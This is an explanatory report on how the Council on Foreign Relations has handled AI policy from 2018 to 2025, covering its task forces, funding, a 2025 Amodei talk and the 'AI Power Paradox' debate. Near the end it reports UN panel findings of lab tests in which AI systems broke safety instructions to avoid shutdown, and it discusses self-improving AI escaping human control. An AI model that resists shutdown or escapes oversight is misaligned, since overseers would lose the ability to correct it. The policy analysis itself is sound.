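# The Council on Foreign Relations and AI policy, 2018 to 2025

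## What the Council on Foreign Relations is and how it works on AI

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is an American foreign policy think tank, publisher and membership organisation. It dates from 1921 and has offices in New York and Washington, DC. By June 2026 it had 5,519 members, among them officials, scholars, executives, journalists and lawyers, according to CFR's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Only US citizens and permanent residents who have applied for citizenship are eligible to join. A candidate needs a nominating letter from a current member and three or four seconding letters, and the board votes on admission. CFR holds nearly a thousand events a year, employs research fellows and publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

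CFR has no institutional position on AI. *Innovation and National Security* (2019) states in its front matter that CFR "takes no institutional positions on policy issues", and each publication's authors are solely responsible for the views in it. A headline that attributes a recommendation to CFR is therefore wrong, because the recommendation came from someone whose work CFR published. How much weight it deserves depends on who made it and how many others agreed, which varies considerably among CFR's four ways of working on AI: task forces, *Foreign Affairs*, fellows' research, and meetings.

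### Task forces

CFR convenes Independent Task Forces to write consensus reports on foreign policy questions, and each task force is solely responsible for what its report says. These reports carry more collective authority than anything else CFR publishes because twenty or more people with reputations at stake have signed each one. Two of them, from 2019 and 2025, deal with AI as part of a wider technological contest with China.

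The process begins with a subject and chairs. James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and William McRaven, a retired admiral, chaired the 2019 group. CFR's *U.S. Economic Security* lists the 2025 chairs as Justin Muzinich, a former deputy Treasury secretary; Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary; and James Taiclet, who runs the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The 2019 group had 20 members and the 2025 group had 25, counting the chairs. Members take part as individuals, so Doug Beck of Apple did not commit the company to the 2019 report when he endorsed it. Observers can join the discussions, but CFR does not ask them to sign.

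The members then deliberate in private, and a project director writes the consensus report. Adam Segal, a CFR fellow, did this for the 2019 report. According to his acknowledgments, the group heard briefings from Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology official, and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and CFR held roundtables for its wider membership in five cities. Two task force members commented on every draft, several more sent Segal edits, and others passed their thoughts to the chairs.

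At the end, CFR asks each member to endorse "the general policy thrust and judgments reached by the group", but not necessarily every finding and recommendation. Members with reservations can write an additional or dissenting view, which appears at the back of the report. Six of the 20 members did so in 2019, and all six also endorsed the report. CFR marks additions and dissents with the same asterisk, so this count alone doesn't show how much disagreement there was.

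A signature is therefore good evidence that a member accepted the report's general direction, but weak evidence that they accepted any particular line. How much the members' agreement shows also depends on who was chosen. CFR describes its task forces as bipartisan, and they do include people from both parties. But 14 of the 20 members in 2019 gave a company or an investment firm as their affiliation, many of them in technology. Agreement in such a group that the government should, for example, spend more on research is less surprising than it would be among randomly chosen CFR members, only about 4 percent of whom work in technology.

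### Foreign Affairs and the fellows

An essay in *Foreign Affairs* represents only its authors' views. No committee has to approve it, so its authors can propose things that a task force would probably weaken. In CFR's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Michael Froman, CFR's president, calls the magazine "editorially independent". It offers authors a large readership, with circulation reaching 222,000 in the year to June 2026. Serving heads of government and former national security advisers both read it and write for it. The most important *Foreign Affairs* essay for this report is "The AI Power Paradox" (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman.

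Fellows in CFR's think tank, the Studies Program, also write under their own names. Their authority rests on their expertise and evidence. In the year to June 2026, they published more than eight hundred articles, op-eds and reports, many of them in newspapers. They also brief members of Congress and testify before them on subjects including semiconductor manufacturing and the national security implications of AI. A fellow's argument can therefore reach a lawmaker without anyone else at CFR having endorsed it.

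Much of the fellows' work on AI comes from the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, which Segal directs. The program covers subjects from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to the governance of AI and the relationship between governments and technology companies, according to CFR's *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*. Kat Duffy, a senior fellow in the program, previously worked in digital rights, partly at the State Department, and directed a task force on the future of the web at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, according to CFR's *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow*. She also directs LEAD AI, which CFR launched in the year to June 2026 to bring together executives, officials and civil society groups on ways of deploying AI that strengthen democratic principles.

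CFR has been adding staff in this area. In the same year it appointed Vinh X. Nguyen as senior fellow for AI, Tony Oweke as research fellow for AI, and Chris McGuire as senior fellow for China and emerging technology.

### Where the money comes from

CFR had operating revenue of $102.3 million in the year to June 2025. The breakdown below is from its annual report for that year and matches the audited accounts in its *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025).

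| Source of revenue, year to June 2025 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and contributions | 29.9 | 29% |
| Investment returns used for operations | 29.1 | 28% |
| *Foreign Affairs* | 12.4 | 12% |
| Annual giving | 11.2 | 11% |
| Membership dues | 10.8 | 11% |
| Corporate memberships and related income | 7.0 | 7% |
| Rent and miscellaneous | 1.8 | 2% |

The largest expense was the Studies Program, at $35.4 million. *Foreign Affairs* cost $13.7 million, somewhat more than it earned.

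CFR has more than a hundred corporate members, which pay $50,000 a year for Bronze membership, $75,000 for Silver, and $100,000 or more for Gold. Several make AI systems or the chips that run them. CFR's *Corporate Members* (2026), current to 23 July 2026, lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Salesforce and TikTok among its Bronze members. A Bronze company gets one private briefing a year from a CFR fellow, and a Gold company gets four. Companies are also invited to small dinners and roundtables with policymakers, which CFR's *Corporate and CEO Programs* advertises as "candid, off‑the‑record exchange".

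A Bronze fee is about one two-thousandth of CFR's revenue, so no single company at that level has much financial influence over it. CFR's biggest recent gift, $50 million from the Sue and Edgar Wachenheim Foundation, went to a centre for peace and security. The personal ties to the AI industry look more significant to me than the fees would suggest, though this is a tentative judgement about an institution with five thousand members.

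Ruth Porat, the president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google, sits on CFR's board and gave between $50,000 and $99,999 to its Annual Fund, according to CFR's *Donor Listing 2024–25* (2025). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave to the Studies Program that year and was a member of the 2019 task force. The defence company Lockheed Martin is a corporate member, and its chief executive co-chaired the 2025 task force. InfluenceWatch's *Council on Foreign Relations* cites a tally by the Think Tank Funding Tracker that ranks CFR sixth among American think tanks for money from Pentagon contractors, at $2,095,000. These ties give the companies regular chances to put their case to the people who write CFR's reports, though none of this shows that a donor changed a conclusion.

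### Dario Amodei's appearance in March 2025

Meetings carry the least institutional authority of the four. Speakers are responsible for their own claims. CFR provides the venue and the questions, along with the audience that attracts the heads of AI companies.

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in CFR's series for business leaders. The transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), records that Froman interviewed him before about 150 people in the hall and 350 online. Questioners included a specialist in illicit trade, a lawyer who lectures at Harvard, and Cam Kerry of the Brookings Institution. Froman invited Amodei to go through the AI policy proposals that Anthropic had recently sent to the White House. Amodei put export controls on chips first. He also wanted the government to test AI models for national security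 risks, help companies guard against industrial espionage, and provide for perhaps fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2027.

Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods or technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. They often cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips are a clear example, since the same processors can train a model for an office or an army. The controls that Amodei defended are meant to keep China from getting enough of these chips to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

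Two months earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that many people took as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei argued the opposite. He said the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability was falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek's model fit that trend. But more chips still produced a better model, and if a billion dollars now bought a much smarter one than before, it mattered more to keep a rival from spending that billion. He conceded that DeepSeek had used some smuggled chips, but said smuggling would not scale to the millions of chips that American companies were about to install.

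Froman asked whether countries with limited access to American chips would turn to China. Amodei replied that they could still host large numbers of American chips if they gave security guarantees, and that Huawei, China's main chip producer, was about four years behind Nvidia. His argument is coherent, but he had a commercial interest in it, since the policy he called the most important for US national security would also hold back his Chinese competitors. CFR also hosted a chip seller, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, in the same series within a year of Amodei.

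Amodei made his most testable claim in an answer about jobs. He thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, between June and September 2025, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Human programmers would still decide what a program was for, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure, and for a while AI would make them more productive. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually as well.

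By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI labs, so Amodei was right about the direction of change and, for companies like his own, right that a large change was near. It is harder to say whether he got the dates right, because "most" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent, and he never specified whose code he meant. Evidence from a few AI labs also doesn't show how much code AI was writing in the rest of the software industry.

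### Works examined below

- **September 2019:** *Innovation and National Security*, the report of the task force that Manyika and McRaven chaired.
- **2023:** "The AI Power Paradox", Bremmer and Suleyman's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, with the debate around it.
- **November 2025:** *U.S. Economic Security*, the report of the task force that Muzinich, Raimondo and Taiclet chaired.
- **2018 to 2025:** the work of CFR fellows on AI governance, chip controls and China.

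## The task force reports of 2019 and 2025 on technology and national security

*The Work Ahead* (2018), a task force report by Edward Alden and Laura Taylor-Kale, looked at how automation was changing American jobs and recommended ways to rebuild the links between work, opportunity and prosperity. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 task force thought many of the 2018 recommendations were still relevant and others needed updating.

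The two later reports are mostly about competition with China.

### The 2019 report: outpacing China

In 2019 the Council on Foreign Relations task force under James Manyika and William McRaven warned that the United States could lose a technological lead it had held since the Second World War. Adam Segal's report, *Innovation and National Security: Keeping Our Edge*, begins with the fall in federal spending on research and development, from 1.2 percent of GDP in 1985 to 0.66 percent in 2016. China's total spending had grown by an average of 18 percent a year since 2000. American companies had greatly increased their own research and development budgets, but they spent most of the money on developing products. The task force argued that companies would not pay for the early, risky science that later products depend on. It cited a study that found nearly a third of recent American patents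 relied on federally funded research.

The report also warned that the armed forces depended on technology they no longer controlled. Private companies were developing it, and the Pentagon was slow to buy it. Investors usually expect a start-up to earn revenue within eighteen months, but the Pentagon could take two years to award a contract. In 2017, roughly 400 of the Air Force's 320,000 or so uniformed members had a formal software development job, and none of the 400 were officers.

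The task force proposed a five-year strategy of more federal research money, more scientists and engineers from home and abroad, faster military adoption of commercial technology, and closer technology ties with allies. It gave these measures priority over export controls and limits on Chinese investment, concluding that "slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it."

They argued that cutting China off costs American companies sales and gives China a reason to build its own suppliers. Their main example was satellites. The United States had tightly controlled sales of space technology to China for three decades, but China became a space power anyway, and American companies' share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 40 percent by 2018.

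This shows that controls can fail when other countries don't share them, but it is a weaker guide to AI. According to the supply-chain appendix of the 2025 report, Japan and the Netherlands supply more than 90 percent of imported chipmaking equipment, so a few governments acting together could withhold a great deal. The 2019 task force never estimated how far either approach would change China's position, so its claim is a judgement rather than a finding. Its members supported keeping Huawei out of American networks and restricting chip sales to the supercomputer maker Sugon, but thought a general ban on selling parts to Huawei was too blunt.

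The task force's biggest recommendation was to raise federal research spending from 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP, or from $146 billion to about $230 billion in 2018 dollars. That is an increase of roughly $84 billion a year, or 57 percent, and it would grow with the economy. The task force also wanted up to $20 billion a year more for universities for five years. It proposed no tax or cut elsewhere to pay for any of this. It described 1.1 percent as the historical average but didn't say which years it had averaged. The average depends heavily on that choice, because the share had been as high as 1.86 percent in 1964.

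### What the 2019 report said about AI

The task force thought the United States led in AI research, specialised chips and talent, although China had overtaken it in the volume of AI research in 2014. It saw data as China's advantage because Chinese organisations could combine health, industrial, internet and mobile data on a huge scale, which might help them design better algorithms. The task force therefore wanted federal agencies to support shared data sets, with privacy protections, for training AI in fields such as health care, farming and transport. It also suggested a national database for security problems.

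The data argument has not held up well. The language models that came to dominate AI learned mainly from text and code on the open internet, which American companies could collect as easily as Chinese ones. Central access to medical or payment records was therefore less useful than the task force expected. As of December 2026, the strongest models are still American, and the best openly released Chinese models are some months behind. The 2025 task force nevertheless repeated that China had greater access to data and might gain an advantage from it.

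The 2019 members had a stronger case about the American AI Initiative, which President Trump launched by executive order in February 2019. The order told agencies to prioritise AI research but gave them no new money, so they would have to take funds from other research. It also set no spending target, so nobody could tell whether an agency had done enough.

Google declined to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, after its engineers protested. The task force treated this as a sign of a dangerous divide between the technology industry and the government, though it noted that 59 percent of a thousand tech workers in a BuzzFeed survey agreed that companies should work on military projects. It mostly proposed contact and persuasion. It said executives should tell their employees that working with the Pentagon gave them the best chance of shaping how it used new technology. That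 argument might convince an engineer who is worried about careless use, but it doesn't answer one who objects to the use itself, and the task force never discussed when a company ought to refuse.

It also proposed a technology alliance, with ten to fifteen countries at first. Members would develop norms for AI governance and coordinate their export controls and investment screening. Without coordination, European, Israeli, Japanese and South Korean companies could take over the sales that American ones gave up. The task force named the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Estonia, Germany, India, Israel and Japan as candidates. The list leaves out the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, without which an allied policy on advanced chips would achieve little.

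The report does not discuss AI accidents or people losing control of AI systems. The closest it comes is half a sentence saying that the Pentagon's AI strategy aimed to lead in "military AI ethics and safety". It does warn that workers will lose jobs, that authoritarian governments will misuse new technology and, above all, that rivals will get ahead. The omission is a serious gap in the case for outpacing China. The task force never considered that a sufficiently advanced AI system could harm the country that built it, in which case building it first would not obviously be safer than slowing everyone down.

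### The additional views of 2019

None of the three additional views in the 2019 report rejects its conclusions. The one most relevant to China is by Laura Tyson, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. She argued that restrictions on trade and investment might slow China's progress but would not stop it, and would probably make China work harder to do without American technology. She wanted to limit restrictions to a few technologies essential to national security and to impose them together with allies.

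Tyson also wanted the two countries to cooperate on climate research, in which they had a shared interest. She credited the success of the Paris Agreement to an earlier deal between them on emissions targets. Alana Ackerson, Steven Denning and Jerry Yang joined her statement. Much of it makes the main report's points more forcefully. The task force had already proposed, for example, including Chinese institutions in research on subjects such as carbon capture. At the end, she adds a new point, suggesting that the United States may have to make some critical products at home or buy them from companies based in allied countries, which became the central theme of the 2025 report.

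DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist, asked in his statement for more money for the national laboratories, whose funding the Trump administration wanted to cut by 30 percent. Raj Shah, who had run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, proposed reopening military bases in places like Boston and San Francisco so that technologists and soldiers would be neighbours.

### What happened to four of the proposals

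Federal research spending did not rise to the target of 1.1 percent of GDP. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised large increases for the science agencies, but Congress appropriated much less than it had authorised. In an additional view to the 2025 report, Tyson described "deep cuts" to basic research in the federal budget. Meanwhile, as the economy grew to about $30 trillion, the target rose to roughly $330 billion.

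The proposed digital service academy would have given students full scholarships in return for government service, typically for five years. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, also recommended such an academy in 2021, but none has opened.

**Green cards for science graduates.** The 2019 task force wanted permanent residence for any foreigner who earned an American master's degree or doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Congress has not adopted this. In 2022 the House passed a bill that would have exempted people with doctorates in these fields from the limits on green cards, but negotiators left the provision out of the CHIPS and Science Act. The 2025 task force made no recommendation on immigration and wrote about training Americans, including electricians and machinists.

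The 2019 proposal for allied export controls has come closest to happening. According to the 2025 task force, American controls on quantum computing equipment from September 2024 matched those of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain. Controls on some biotechnology equipment followed in January 2025, in line with Australia, Britain and the European Union. But governments coordinated these measures one technology at a time rather than through the standing alliance the 2019 task force had designed, and advanced chips kept reaching China despite the controls.

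It is hard to credit the 2019 report with any of this. Officials had long known that export controls work badly when an ally sells a substitute, and Segal's endnotes cite a 2017 article by Mark Hagerott and James Stavridis that had already called for a national cyber academy. If the report had any influence, it was most plausibly through Schmidt, who belonged to the task force before his commission endorsed the academy. But he could have encountered the idea elsewhere, and it has not led to an academy.

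The 2019 report's forecasts did better than its proposals. It predicted that China would soon be one of the leading powers in AI, and according to the 2025 task force, Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones on four major benchmarks by an average of 80 percent in 2024. This shows that the members read the trend correctly, but not that their forecast changed what anyone in government did.

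### The 2025 report: subsidies and supply chains

Only Tyson served on both task forces. The second, led by Justin Muzinich, Gina Raimondo and James Taiclet, set out to decide when the government should intervene in markets for national security. *U.S. Economic Security*, by the CFR fellow Jonathan Hillman, uses "economic security" mainly to mean maintaining American leadership in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

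The members thought intervention was easiest to justify where markets fail, and they worried most about two failures. Private investors put too little into some strategically important technologies, such as quantum computers, because the returns are distant and uncertain. Companies also buy too many critical supplies from unfriendly countries, because a company that buys the cheapest Chinese component keeps the savings while the whole country bears the risk that China will stop selling.

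American AI suffers much more from reliance on foreign supplies than from a lack of investment. American investment in AI came to $114 billion in 2024, of which $109 billion was private, so the task force saw no need to fund AI companies. It focused on the materials and parts that go into chips and data centres. China supplied about 30 percent of America's printed circuit boards, 70 percent of its rare earths and nearly all of its heavy rare earths. Three of the task force's main AI recommendations were to subsidise the production of such inputs in the United States.

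| What the 2025 task force would subsidise | Public cost | Private investment it expected | Jobs it expected to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals for chipmaking | $3 billion | Up to $17 billion | 15,600 |
| Assembly of circuit boards for AI servers | $900 million | $1.6 billion | Up to 8,200 |
| Substrates, which connect chips to circuit boards | $750 million | Over $2 billion | Up to 14,000 |

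The public cost is about $123,000 per job. The private investment figures, which draw on McKinsey analysis, need more caution. The circuit board grants would cover up to 35 percent of a plant's capital cost. If $900 million is 35 percent, the plants cost about $2.6 billion and companies pay the remaining $1.7 billion, which is almost exactly the investment the grants would supposedly attract. The substrate figure fits the same pattern, since a 25 percent tax credit costing $750 million leaves companies paying $2.25 billion.

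These numbers therefore look like the companies' share of the cost. They measure the effect of the subsidy only if companies would otherwise build none of the plants. The task force argued, plausibly, that American costs are too high for circuit board makers to move without help, but it did not estimate how many plants companies would build anyway.

The task force members wanted fewer export controls and higher penalties for violating them. The Commerce Department had 190 enforcement staff in 2021, when the United States made more than 32 million exports of dual-use items. The department's largest fine, $300 million, was more than twice the estimated profit on the illegal sales but less than the revenue. A fine that size would not deter a seller who cares only about money if the chance of getting caught is below about half. The task force recommended fines of up to twice the revenue and more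 liability for banks that knowingly help. It also recommended reviewing each control about every four years and dropping those on goods that are widely available around the world.

Both task forces thought that controls could only buy time, but they differed more on how to use it. The 2019 task force wanted to outpace China chiefly by paying for research and attracting scientists, while the 2025 task force wanted to subsidise factories, stockpile minerals and have the Pentagon buy quantum computers. This was partly a change of degree, since the 2019 members had already endorsed a "moonshot approach to industrial policy", with public research money and early government purchases. But the 2025 report has no target for total research spending, and the cuts to basic research come up only in Tyson's additional view.

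The 2025 report is also much less critical of the White House. The 2019 task force criticized Trump's tariffs for raising the cost of imported components. The 2025 task force did not focus on tariffs and presented several proposals as building on the administration's plans. This may have made the report more persuasive to the administration, but tariffs affect the price of many of the parts it wanted American companies to secure.

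The 2025 report discusses losing control of AI no more than the 2019 report did. It warns that AI can strengthen cyberattacks, surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are all dangers from people using AI. Raimondo had set up the US AI Safety Institute as commerce secretary, and the report mentions the institute in her biography at the back but not in its argument.

### Did the members stand to gain?

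The week after the 2025 report came out, Responsible Statecraft's *Booming tech sector wants govt intervention for 'national security'* accused the task force of being "riddled with conflicts of interests", saying that many members had a financial interest in the industries they wanted the government to support. The outlet belongs to the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint.

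Taiclet's company, Lockheed Martin, gets 73 percent of its revenue from the US government and is building AI into its weapons. The report's roster lists Thomas Donilon as a former national security adviser, but he is also vice chairman of BlackRock, an asset manager that is investing billions in AI infrastructure. The roster lists Michèle Flournoy under her consultancy, WestExec Advisors, and she also sits on the board of the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

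The best reply is that these positions were all public. The report's biographies disclose both Donilon's job at BlackRock and Flournoy's seat at Booz Allen. People who run supply chains also know things about them that officials don't. Responsible Statecraft went too far in saying that the members were not independent experts or analysts. Ten of the 25 gave a university or think tank as their affiliation, including Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry. Executives of JPMorganChase and Citigroup also endorsed the report even though at least one of its recommendations, to increase banks' liability for export violations, goes against their employers' interests.

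However, a biography doesn't reveal how much money a member has at stake, and the report doesn't say whether anyone stood aside when their own industry came up. Responsible Statecraft could also have chosen better examples. The circuit board grants would help companies that build AI servers, such as Dell, whose chief supply chain officer was a member. McKinsey's Jonathan Spaner was both a member and part of the team that advised the task force on supply chains and private investment.

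The clearest case is arms exports. The task force wanted the Export-Import Bank to devote up to 10 percent of its portfolio to financing them, and perhaps 20 percent later. It also wanted embassies to form "deal teams" to advance foreign military sales. Lockheed would obviously benefit. China's hold on rare earths is a real problem no matter who points it out, and readers can check the figures. The report barely explains how the arms proposals would help the United States lead in AI, quantum technology or biotechnology, so they rest much more on the members' judgement.

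## "The AI Power Paradox" and the debate in Foreign Affairs

Both task forces assumed that Washington could shape AI if it spent and regulated well. Ian Bremmer, head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, were much less sure. "The AI Power Paradox" (Bremmer and Suleyman 2023) argued that AI was moving out of governments' reach and that states would have to govern it together with the companies that build it. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT came out.

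The essay builds on Bremmer's argument in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021) that the world was becoming "technopolar", meaning that large technology companies rival states in power.

### Why states alone would fail

The paradox is that AI creates problems for governments and changes so quickly that those problems keep getting harder to solve. Bremmer and Suleyman start with speed, saying that the computing power used to train the most advanced models had grown tenfold a year for a decade, or five billion times in all.

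That rate is too high. At a CFR meeting in September 2023, also called *The AI Power Paradox*, Suleyman illustrated it with a program that his former company DeepMind had built in 2013 to play Atari games. The program was small for its day. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had used more than a hundred times as much computation. Growth since AlexNet is closer to fivefold a year, which is still far too fast for any legislature to keep up with.

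Bremmer and Suleyman next argue that AI spreads, because a model is much easier to copy than a missile. Meta's Llama-1, for example, leaked within days of its release. They expected free versions of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals, but the delay has since shrunk to months.

Bremmer and Suleyman then argue that outside China a handful of companies decide what AI can do and who may use it. This claim has held up well. A UN panel of 40 experts found in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that 91 percent of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. But Bremmer and Suleyman go too far when they say companies will determine AI's path "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do". In the same essay, they credit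 American export controls with holding China back, so by their own account Washington's policies do affect AI's path.

The US and Chinese governments each fear falling behind the other more than they fear AI itself, so both regard a pause as unilateral disarmament. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that treaties among governments would come too late and leave out the companies that make the decisions.

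### Technoprudentialism

Their alternative takes its name from macroprudential regulation, in which financial authorities protect the whole banking system rather than individual banks. Technoprudentialism would manage AI's risks to global stability in a similar way, without choking off innovation. It has five principles:

- Precautionary: prevent harm in advance, because some of it may be irreversible, and make developers show that their systems are reasonably safe.
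- Agile: change the rules as AI changes.
- Inclusive: let companies attend international summits and sign agreements, and give scientists, trade unions and others a seat too.
- Impermeable: cover every country and the whole supply chain, from chips to users.
- Targeted: match the tool to the risk, from voluntary guidance to strict enforcement.

Agility and impermeability are hard to combine, since rules that nearly two hundred governments must accept are slow to change.

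Bremmer and Suleyman wanted at least three new regimes. One was a global scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which would assess AI and its risks, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy solutions. Under another, the United States and China would agree on limits and a third party would police them. This regime would apply the monitoring and verification methods of arms control to advanced chips and data centres, which are easier to count than software.

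The last is a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central bankers and regulators look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate their responses. It would respond to AI crises and deal directly with the largest companies. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

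The proposed board would have much more power than its model, the Financial Stability Board, which relies on peer pressure because its decisions don't bind its members. According to Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), financial governance works largely "above" normal politics because everyone recognises it as an important public good. Governments generally all lose when banks collapse, but in Bremmer and Suleyman's account of the AI race, both superpowers expect a winner, so it is hard to see why either would let a technical board overrule it.

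### AI that improves itself

Bremmer and Suleyman thought developers would soon build systems that could improve themselves, and wrote that this "should give everyone pause". They also described the danger of an artificial general intelligence that copies and improves itself beyond human control. They called this danger "admittedly speculative" but wanted governance to take it into account from the outset.

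None of the three regimes includes a plan for this threat. "The AI Power Paradox" expresses hope that it would give Washington and Beijing strong reasons to cooperate on containment. The article doesn't say what either government should do if a company were close to building such a system, or what evidence should make the company stop.

Suleyman and Bremmer may have disagreed about how serious the problem was. At the CFR meeting, Suleyman named self-improvement and autonomy as capabilities that existing law didn't cover. Bremmer worried that much of the talk about robots taking over was "performative", and that it drew attention away from things companies didn't want governments to regulate.

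Their worry looks less speculative now. The UN panel cited a report that AI was writing 75 percent of developers' new code, a figure that comes from Google, and warned that this feedback loop could make AI harder to control. It described laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. This doesn't prove that anyone will lose control of AI, but it makes the essay's missing plan a more serious gap than it would have seemed to most readers in 2023.

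### If one gap is enough

The demand for impermeability is a problem for the whole scheme. Bremmer and Suleyman contrast AI with climate change, where every country's efforts add up. They say AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because "a single breakout algorithm could cause untold damage."

Taken literally, this means that a regime covering all but one country might be no better than none. No arms treaty has met that standard. Nine states have nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet few people would call the treaty worthless. Bremmer and Suleyman also concede that governments can do little to stop a trained model from spreading. The UN panel found that developers cannot withdraw an open model after release. The proposed board's power to take models down would therefore come too late for any model that people had already copied.

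A less ambitious version is easier to defend. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and by the UN panel's figures the United States has 75 percent of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 percent. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover most of the places where a dangerous new ability is likely to appear first. Open models, which anyone can run, would follow, but the delay would give people time to fix vulnerable software or prepare for new biological threats. That time would be worth having even if open models stay only months behind, and gaining it wouldn't require every country to sign.

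Aleksei Turbov of Cambridge's Bennett School departs further from the essay's premise. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) argues that many forums are already aligning around shared problems without demanding uniform rules, and that this makes governance more resilient. That seems plausible for uses such as AI in hospitals. It is less reassuring when the danger is one widely copied model, since a single lax jurisdiction could allow its release.

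### A seat for the companies

Suleyman's company, Inflection, stood to gain a place in the negotiations he proposed. The essay discloses that Inflection was among the seven developers that had made voluntary safety pledges in July 2023. Inflection also kept its model closed, so strict controls on open models would have fallen mainly on its competitors. But some of the proposals went against its interests, especially the requirement that developers prove their systems safe.

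Bremmer and Suleyman recognised the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own ends. As safeguards, they proposed that states keep a final veto, that companies be excluded from some decisions, and that many other groups take part. But a veto can stop a bad agreement only if officials can tell that it is bad, and Bremmer and Suleyman themselves say that governments neither understand nor control AI.

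The essay's best safeguard is its proposal that regulators employ people with the right skills and get direct access to key models, so that officials would not have to take a company's word for what its system can do. "The AI Power Paradox" doesn't say who would pay for this or how a regulator would compete with AI companies for staff. In 2026, the UN panel found that companies still designed most safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly saw the test data that developers chose to share.

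"The AI Power Paradox" praises the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, as an example of an inclusive forum. The essay doesn't mention that Suleyman had been one of the partnership's first co-chairs. It is also a poor example, because the digital rights group Access Now left the partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes.

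Bremmer told the CFR audience that he was "not super comfortable" with companies and governments ruling together. He would have preferred something else if he thought there were ten years to get governance right, and if American government were more stable. That makes the companies' role in governing an emergency measure, but "The AI Power Paradox" gives no date or condition for ending it. In March 2024 Suleyman left Inflection to run Microsoft's consumer AI division.

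### Rotenberg's letter and Toner's alternative

Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, complained in a letter to *Foreign Affairs* that Bremmer and Suleyman had ignored earlier policy work. At the CFR meeting he told them that governments had been working on AI for almost a decade, through the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Suleyman apologised and joked that his co-author was terrible at research.

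Rotenberg had a good point. The OECD adopted principles for AI in 2019, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed a version of them a month later. Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI, inspired by the IPCC, in 2018. "The AI Power Paradox" mentions neither the principles nor the proposed panel. Rotenberg was less fair in listing the EU's AI Act among the omissions, because Bremmer and Suleyman discuss it and call it the most ambitious attempt at AI regulation anywhere.

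Bremmer replied that he knew about the earlier work but that national leaders had not made it a priority. The subject had never come up in his decades of conversations with them, and now it came up in every one. This explains why new institutions had become politically possible in 2023, but not why they should start from scratch, as the essay recommends, rather than build on what the OECD and others had done.

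Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was then also on OpenAI's board, argued for starting with existing domestic institutions. In her view, the Federal Aviation Administration should handle AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration should handle it in medical devices, with enough money, expertise and legal authority to do so. Lawmakers should then look for problems that existing agencies don't cover. She worried that people too often began by looking for one bill or one agency to deal with every AI problem, which was "never going to work".

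"Strongly agree," said Suleyman, although he had just co-written an essay about rebuilding regulation from the ground up. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because Toner was talking about AI in industries that already have regulators. An aviation regulator can keep an unsafe autopilot out of an aircraft, but it has no authority over a company that is training a system to improve its own code. New institutions would be most useful for filling gaps of that kind.

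### The scientific panel

The scientific body has come closer to being realized than the other two regimes. UN members committed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to creating a scientific panel, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025, according to Onmanorama (2026). The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

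The AI panel differs from what Bremmer and Suleyman proposed in that its mandate excludes military AI and it may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments also have less of a stake in its findings than in those of the IPCC, whose summaries they approve line by line. Bremmer told the CFR audience that the climate panel's great achievement was getting 193 countries to agree on the nature of the problem. The AI panel's 40 members serve as individuals and are solely responsible for the text, so a government can ignore the text without contradicting anything it has signed.

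Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in a review separate from the UN panel, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the review, also co-chairs the UN panel.

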